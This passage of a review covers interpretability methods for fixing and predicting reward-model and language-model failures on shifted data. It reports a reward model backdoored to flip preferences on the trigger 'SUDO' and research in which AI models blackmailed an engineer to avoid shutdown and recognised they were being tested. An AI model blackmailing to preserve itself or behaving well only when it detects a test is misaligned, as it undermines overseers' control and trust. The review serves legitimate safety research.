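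Features identified in one reward model also affected the other five, but with larger losses of accuracy. In one of these models, Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard pairs, where the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs, where the right answer did. Tulu's accuracy also fell by ten points on Normal pairs, where formatting could not help or mislead, so the edit had removed something that the model used to judge content. With features from its own activations, Tulu lost only 0.2 points on Normal pairs.

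### Changes designed to reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a harsher test. The researchers started with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly and made small changes until the ranking flipped. In one method, they paraphrased the words that most influenced the score. In another, they added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase, such as "This response is helpful and safe", to the worse one. A third method used a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

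They tried two corrections based on sparse autoencoders. Feature steering finds the autoencoder features that become most active after such changes and suppresses them. Residual correction leaves the model alone and adds a term to its score:

corrected score = original score + w·z + b

Here z is the list of autoencoder feature values, rescaled to a standard range. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to restore the right ranking on changed pairs and to keep the scores of ordinary answers nearly the same.

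The table shows the share of flipped rankings that each correction restored on pairs about harmlessness. Brackets show accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, where the original Llama and Qwen models scored 87.0% and 83.0%, respectively. Raw steering makes a similar correction directly on the activations.

| Reward model and change | Raw steering | Feature steering | Residual correction |
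|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | 8.0% (87.0%) | 29.5% (81.4%) | 20.5% (87.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added phrases | 10.3% (85.1%) | 25.2% (81.3%) | 81.3% (86.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | 28.6% (82.9%) | 44.0% (59.6%) | 33.3% (83.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, added phrases | 40.8% (16.9%) | 60.5% (57.9%) | 95.2% (82.6%) |

Feature steering restored fewer than two thirds of the rankings in every row and lowered the Qwen model's general accuracy by more than 20 points. It worked much better against the trigger word in the sabotaged model, probably because one unusual word strongly activates only a few features. There it restored 95.1% of rankings, compared with 21.3% for residual correction.

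Residual correction has the best overall results, but it is closer to last-layer retraining than to SHIFT. It learns its weights by minimizing a loss on labelled pairs, and nobody has to examine what any feature represents. It also learns from examples in which the misleading phrase and the correct ranking conflict. Its success with added phrases is therefore evidence that disambiguating data work well when combined with good features. It helped the Llama and Qwen models much less against paraphrases, which vary the wording in many ways instead of repeating one cue.

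### A comparison with retraining

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, compared an internal edit directly with fine-tuning. Their method changes only the last step of a reward model, where the score is w·h + b. Here h is the final activation and w is a list of weights called the reward head. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Use measurements and controlled rewrites to tie selected features to named properties, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For example, lengthening an answer should raise the length feature.
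2. For each property, calculate the direction C in which the activations vary together with its feature.
3. Reduce the reward head's dependence on that direction: w′ = w − λ·(w·C / C·C)·C. With λ = 1, moving an activation along C no longer changes the score.
4. Choose λ on held-out data, so that it changes the scores as much as possible while the loss of accuracy stays within a fixed limit.
5. For a new dataset, rank the properties by how strongly they are related to the scores and how much each edit would change the scores. Apply the edits at the top of the list.

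Step 5 uses answers from the new dataset but not people's preferences between them. A small unlabelled sample is usually enough. With 100 examples from each part of a dataset, the chosen properties matched those chosen from the full data in 89% of trials. People still have to list the suspected shortcuts, and the ranking cannot show whether a dataset gives good reasons to reward one of those properties.

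Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning. One uses RRM, an existing procedure designed to make reward models less sensitive to superficial properties. The other trains on the original data mixed with the same controlled rewrites that the edit uses. The second is a useful control because it gives the behavioural method much of the information available to the edit. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict is a set of human preferences in which style and preference conflict, and JudgeBiasBench covers several known biases.

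| Method | RM-Bench, Hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning with RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The combined edits beat both kinds of fine-tuning on average in all three tests. Their largest lead was on Arena-StyleConflict, although the edited models did no better than guessing on that test. RRM beat the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models, by 1.6 and 3.7 points. The edits also had the advantage of adapting to unlabelled answers from each test, which the fine-tuned models did not do.

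These tests emphasise cases where superficial properties mislead the model, so they barely measure how much the edit harms performance elsewhere. SteerRM's gains on Hard pairs came with losses on Easy ones. The same could happen here, although the limit in step 4 should reduce the harm on data similar to the original training data. Another fair comparison would be to refit only the reward head on balanced pairs, since last-layer retraining did well on Waterbirds with little compute.

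The direction of the edit mattered more than the autoencoder. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the autoencoder's own direction for the same property, the average gains from one edit fell from 6–16 points to about half a point. Dreyer and colleagues had found the same advantage for directions like C in image classifiers.

Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to train two language models and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words when trained with the original reward model, but only to 285 words with the edited one, which also led to slightly higher judged quality (4.5 against 4.3 out of 10). For Llama-3.2-3B, judged quality was the same with either reward model, but the edited one led to less flattery and padding. The edit therefore kept some of its effect while a language model was learning to raise its score, a harder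 condition than a fixed test set.

### Retraining with a divided representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, retrained the whole reward model instead. Their method, CausalRM, divides the final activation into two parts and predicts the score from only one, called the causal part. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the model so that these predictions fail. Other terms in the training objective limit how much information each part holds and require the two together to reconstruct the original activation. As with Müller and Berens's method, the researchers choose these constraints in advance and do not inspect the trained network.

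The table compares CausalRM with standard training. The mathematics model was trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, and the dialogue model on helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The out-of-distribution columns show averages over five other datasets for mathematics and four for dialogue.

| Method | Mathematics, in-distribution | Mathematics, out-of-distribution | Dialogue, in-distribution | Dialogue, out-of-distribution |
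|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

The gains are modest, about two points on familiar data and two and a half on new data, but with almost no loss elsewhere. The largest decline was on MATH, from 60.2% to 58.4%. CausalRM also had higher average accuracy than two other methods that change how a reward model represents answers.

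Yang and colleagues then deliberately created a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. So when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model lost 11.4 points on familiar dialogue and 5.8 on new dialogue, while CausalRM lost 1.7 and 1.1.

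The training objective does not fully explain this success. CausalRM removes information that predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part. Since the phrase predicts those preferences, the objective if anything favours placing it in the causal part. Calling that part causal does not identify which predictive features are shortcuts, and Lin and colleagues' argument implies that the training pairs alone cannot identify them either. The limit on information may have helped, although a rival method with a similar limit lost 4.0 points on familiar dialogue.

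CausalRM and the internal edits have not been evaluated on the same test, so their gains are not comparable. The edits are better suited to an already trained reward model with a suspected shortcut, since they leave all or nearly all of its weights unchanged. CausalRM needs no list of shortcuts, but it requires retraining the model, and researchers cannot tell from the result which shortcuts the model has stopped using.

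### Training on advice about ethical dilemmas

The best recent case for the behavioural side is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper examined which kinds of training would stop this behaviour in older Claude models and carry over to different situations.

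Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. Another method trained the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, for instance when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. This cut the model's own misbehaviour on the original test to about zero, even though in the test the model faced the temptation itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

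Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a blog summary of the work, reports that training on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical deliberation to those responses lowered it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice achieved as much as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

A likely reason is that a model could score equally well on the test-like cases by learning to act on good values or by learning only to behave well in stories about an AI system facing shutdown. The advice contains no such stories, so only something more general could carry over to the test. Better training data had helped image classifiers in a similar way. The researchers didn't have to examine the model's activations, but they did have to know which behaviour they wanted and what a different enough situation would look like.

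Later results on the original test are weaker evidence. skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why* quotes Anthropic's statement that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. But a perfect score on a well-known test does not by itself show that the training generalized, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

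Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that varied training can also teach a model to work out what its grader wants, so more variety is not a complete solution. Kutasov and colleagues could distinguish the effects of the two kinds of training only because they also audited the models in situations unlike the original test, where training on test-like cases had made no difference.

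## Whether internal evidence predicts behaviour on new data

Knowing how a model works could help developers even if they don't edit it. If they could tell from its activations which answers are likely to be wrong, they could pass those cases to a person. Researchers have predicted errors this way on a few narrow tasks, after working out how the model solves them. Attempts with general-purpose sparse autoencoders have mostly failed.

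### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a prompt correctly. They used five tasks:

- **Price range:** say whether an item's price lies between two bounds.
- **Names:** read a sentence with two names, one of which appears twice, and give the other one.
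- **Cities:** name the country that a city is in.
- **Multiple choice:** answer exam questions from MMLU.
- **Refusal:** obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

The researchers then changed details that should not affect the right answer. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with another currency, used Chinese names, or gave the exam questions a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". They deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%. Outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, so "in-distribution" here means prompts like those the researchers had used to study how the model solves the task.

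The measure is AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same as the AUC in the pneumonia study. Here it is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing yields 0.5.

### The two methods on the price-range task

Both methods start from a causal account of the task, which lists the intermediate results the model computes and how its answer depends on them. For the price range, earlier research had found two checks:

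- L: is the price above the lower bound?
- U: is the price below the upper bound?

The answer is "yes" if both are true and "no" otherwise. Huang and colleagues first had to find where Llama represents each check. Suppose the model correctly answers "no" for a $6 item and a range of $8 to $12, where L is false and U is true. It also correctly answers "yes" for a $5 item and a range of $2 to $9, where both are true. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for these two prompts, the researchers replace h₁ with

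h′ = (h₁ − P·h₁) + P·h₂

where P projects onto a small part of the activation space. Nguyen and Tan used the same kind of swap for race. If P contains exactly the information about L, the swap makes L true in the first prompt, and the answer should change to "yes". Training adjusts P until many such swaps give the answers that the causal account predicts. The best places for the swap were layers 8 to 10 for L and layers 11 and 12 for U, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

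The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model's answer to a new prompt came from these checks:

1. Infer the checks from the model's answer. If it said "yes", both should be true.
2. Copy the activations for one check from the new prompt into an old prompt that the model answered correctly.
3. Use the causal account to work out how the old answer should now read. Copying a true L into the $6 example should turn "no" into "yes".
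4. Repeat this with several old prompts and with the other check. The score is the share of trials in which the model gives the predicted answer.

When the model answers "yes" to a new prompt whose price is too low, its activations may still represent L as false. Copying them into the $6 example then leaves that example's answer at "no". This mismatch lowers the score, which is a sign that the "yes" is probably wrong. A "no" is harder to analyse, because the model seems to skip the second check when the first one fails.

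The second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the value of a check from the activations that P selects. The score for a new prompt is the highest probability the classifier gives any value. If it gives a probability of 0.97 that L is true, the score is 0.97. If the probability is 0.55, the activation lies near the boundary between true and false, and the score is 0.55. Value probing takes less compute than the first method because it needs no additional runs with old prompts, but it cannot detect an error when the model clearly represents the wrong value.

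Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. A confidence score is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. An ordinary correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. Unlike the correctness probe, counterfactual simulation and value probing need no examples of wrong answers.

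### Results on familiar and changed prompts

The table shows the AUC-ROC for one change in each task. The confidence column gives the highest score among four versions, which favours that method because a developer would have to choose a version in advance.

| Task and prompts | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
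| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Cities, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Multiple choice, misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
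| Refusal, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Refusal, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the price-range task, in-distribution tests were again a poor predictor of performance on new data. The ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, so a developer would probably have chosen it, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

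Counterfactual simulation's advantage over the confidence score grew with the size of the shift. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and both methods had an AUC-ROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

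Knowing where the model represents the checks explains only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues also trained a correctness probe on the activations at those places. With a different currency, it reached 0.693, compared with 0.627 for the probe on the last token and 0.856 for counterfactual simulation. So most of the improvement in this case came from swapping the activations to test them. In the multiple-choice and refusal tasks, the relevant activations were at the last token, and the two probes had almost identical results.

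The study does not compare counterfactual simulation with a behavioural test that uses the same amount of computation. Counterfactual simulation runs the model many times to see whether an answer stays the same when irrelevant details change. A behavioural test could instead reword the new prompt many times and check whether the answer stays the same. Lee and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, neighbourhood invariance, as promising because it requires only a choice of suitable changes to the input and has remained reliable on shifted data where other methods failed. Without this comparison, the results show that causal features predict errors better than other internal features and confidence scores, but not that they predict errors better than the best behavioural method.

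In general, the better the swaps worked on familiar prompts, the better the swapped activations predicted correctness. But some activations in early layers predicted correctness poorly even though they strongly affected the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model computes these early results easily, whether or not its final answer is correct.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

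Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked about whole models instead of single answers. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- **Counting:** the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** the numbers are equal, and no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it or at it.

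The string `(())` satisfies both the nesting rule and the counting rule, and `())()` satisfies neither, so both strings could appear in training. The test strings, such as `))((`, satisfy only the counting rule, so they distinguish the two rules, which the training data did not. A model that follows the nesting rule labels every test string false and scores 100%, while a model that follows the counting rule labels them all true and scores 0%.

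The models had one to three layers and differed in width, random seed and the strength of a penalty on large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings but behaved very differently on the test strings. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%. Another 18 answered according to the first bracket alone, which gave them about 55%. These 18 could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets about half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, an internal mechanism with no visible effect on familiar data can determine a model's answers after a shift.

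Li and colleagues looked at attention to predict the rule. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions in a text. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers examined the weights at the end of each string, where the model gives its label.

In `())()`, the third and fifth brackets violate the nesting rule, because at those points there have been more closing than opening brackets. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights separated such violations from all other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. They found two main types:

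- A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more weight to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other positions if it is not.

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings got more than half of the test strings right under the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that scored above half had such a head, so checking for one would have missed the other 32%.

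A developer already knows a model's size and training settings, so Li and colleagues checked whether the heads add anything to them. They measured how often each predictor ranked a random model that followed nesting above one that did not:

| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight penalty | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
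| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The settings were the best predictor when the researchers had already seen how similar models behaved. For a combination of depth and weight penalty they had not seen, the settings were little better than guessing, while the attention patterns kept much of their predictive value. The general statistics, such as the largest weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, even though these statistics are defined without reference to the nesting rule.

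The second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question begins with "Does" but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences, and 59 of the models had at least one such head.

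Of those 59 models, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did too. The head therefore helped predict which models would follow the rule, but a developer who relied on it would have been wrong about roughly a quarter of the 59.

### A useful sign that is not a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns produce the behaviour they predict. They made every head in the bracket models give equal weight to all earlier positions, which removes the patterns but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, models with violation-detecting heads became less accurate, as expected if those heads help to apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so their attention patterns had made them less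 likely to follow the nesting rule, even though those patterns predicted that they would follow it. Replacing each pattern with its average, or changing one head at a time, gave the same result.

The conflict depends on how the heads are sorted. Li and colleagues used a head's behaviour on familiar strings for the predictions, but its behaviour on test strings for this ablation result. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. When the researchers sorted heads by familiar strings alone, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the test strings. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and also oppose it, but it is weaker evidence that this is true of the signs a developer could observe before the shift.

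The question models are a simpler example of an internal sign that has no causal role. Ablating the informative heads in all 59 models changed the use of the main-clause rule by an average of +0.2 or −0.7 percentage points, depending on the kind of ablation. Neither change was statistically significant, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

A feature inside a model can predict the model's behaviour without causing it if both result from the same training process. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers, but dyeing the hair would not change the response. Sign-matching heads may likewise be a by-product of learning to nest brackets, or they may help on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

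A developer may be able to use the sign to decide which of several models to deploy, but it does not identify a component to edit. Strengthening the sign-matching heads to encourage nesting could discourage it instead. An ablation that has little effect on familiar data also does not prove that a component is unimportant, since the effects of ablation on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup components can compensate on familiar data but become unreliable after a shift.

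This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features are more reliable than others, because the two studies made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model, and a feature that plays no part in producing an answer is unlikely to indicate whether that answer is right. Li and colleagues compared many models, where a shared training history can connect a head with a rule. Signs based on this kind of connection are also much harder to check in practice. Li and colleagues had hundreds of small models and knew which strings would separate the two rules, whereas a developer usually has one large model and does not know which rules compete.

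### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder seems to offer the same benefit without a separate study of each task. Its features are learned in advance, and a probe that uses only a few recognisable ones should have less opportunity to pick up shortcuts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it mainly with a logistic regression on the original activations.

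The autoencoder features gave no advantage on average with ample data, few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The researchers also tested the probes on shifted data for eight tasks. They translated the text into other languages for three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for three more, and used existing harder versions of the last two. The probes on autoencoder features often lost more accuracy than ordinary logistic regression and did worse overall.

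One possible reason is that these probes relied on shortcuts, which a person could recognise and remove. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where the probes had transferred badly. They took the eight most distinctive features for each task, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. They also told the second model what kind of shift the new data would involve. They then removed features from the bottom of the ranking.

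Using only the most relevant feature instead of eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, and did not help in the third. The first task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English, and the shifted data were French translations. The table shows how well five of the eight features for this task worked on their own.

| Rank by relevance | Description of the feature | AUC, English | AUC, French |
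|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | indoor locations and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 4 | parts of a house, such as the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 7 | technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The eight-feature probe's AUC on the French text must have been about 0.62, so removing seven features recovered only around 6% of the loss. The remaining feature's description matched the task exactly, so it was not a shortcut in the usual sense, but the feature was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The description was accurate for the text on which the autoencoder's users had examined the feature, but it gave no indication that the feature would fail on French. The feature that ranked last, for laboratory equipment, transferred slightly better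 than the one that ranked first.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post by the study's two lead researchers, says that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when the researchers built stronger alternatives. For example, probes on autoencoder features beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of tasks when both used just the last token. Letting the autoencoder probes combine information from all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could do the same.

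### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar failure in 2025. Their probes had to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. This was difficult because of jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, and harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in that text. The researchers trained the probes on four jailbreaks and two such harmless requests, then tested them on different ones.

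They expected probes on a few autoencoder features to transfer better than a linear probe on all the activations, but found the opposite:

- The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the shifted test.
- A probe on one autoencoder feature was much worse and could not even fit the training data.
- With about 20 features, a probe fitted the familiar data almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the shifted test.
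- Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations lowered its AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the shifted test. A reconstruction can therefore seem almost complete on familiar data but lack information that matters after a shift.

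Smith and colleagues give other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or the autoencoder may not have learned the right ones. The autoencoder may also represent shortcuts as clearly as the core feature, in which case using fewer features gives no reason to favour the core feature. This last explanation fits Lin and colleagues' argument that the training examples alone cannot identify the shortcut.

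The autoencoders did help the researchers improve the data. One of the most predictive features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score partly reflects what they learned from the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same pattern by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe, although this method might miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important.

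After these results, the DeepMind team gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should test their methods on measurable tasks connected to safety goals.

Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, disputes what the probing results mean. In a public discussion of the DeepMind report, Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a rule with fewer features is not guaranteed to generalize better. Marks considers a test fair if it lets a person use their understanding to accept or reject features, as SHIFT does. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to that test and recovered little performance, but it covered only three tasks and relied on language models to judge short feature descriptions.

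Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when developers know about a shortcut but cannot collect data that separate it from the core feature. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks also conceded that the success of word deletion on *Bias in Bios* had lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder tasks.

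### Why the narrow causal accounts worked better

Huang and colleagues, whose predictions succeeded, started with a specific claim about how the model solves one task. They tested the claim by swapping activations and checking the resulting answers, then tested it again on each new prompt. An autoencoder feature does not come with such a test. Its description can fail in another language, as with "living room", and the autoencoder may miss the important information. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

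The variety of the training data may also partly explain why ordinary probes failed badly in the price-range task but transferred almost perfectly in the test with harmful requests. The price-range probe learned from prompts in a single format, while the harmful-request probe learned from several jailbreaks and from harmless requests with alarming words, so its training data separated harmful intent from many of its usual signs. Nobody has tested whether a correctness probe trained on several currencies and formats would match counterfactual simulation.

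Another experiment, by Anthropic in 2026, also found no benefit from general-purpose tools. AI agents read a transcript of a model's behaviour and judged whether a change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Some agents could also use a tool that interprets the model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activations in words. None of these agents did better than an agent with only the transcript. Training models on examples of such changes did improve their predictions of their own behaviour, including in settings the training had not covered.

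Narrow accounts take a lot of work, because someone has to develop and verify one for each task. A partial account can be enough. For the multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects the position of an option, not how it solves problems in law or algebra. But on those questions, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than the confidence score on familiar prompts, and only slightly better with the misleading option. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the important failures that behavioural methods miss.

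The causal account also has to describe an acceptable way of solving the task. Suppose someone verified that a pneumonia detector recognises the hospital and then predicts that hospital's usual diagnosis. On X-rays from a new hospital, counterfactual simulation could confirm that the detector was still using this mechanism and give its wrong answers a high score.
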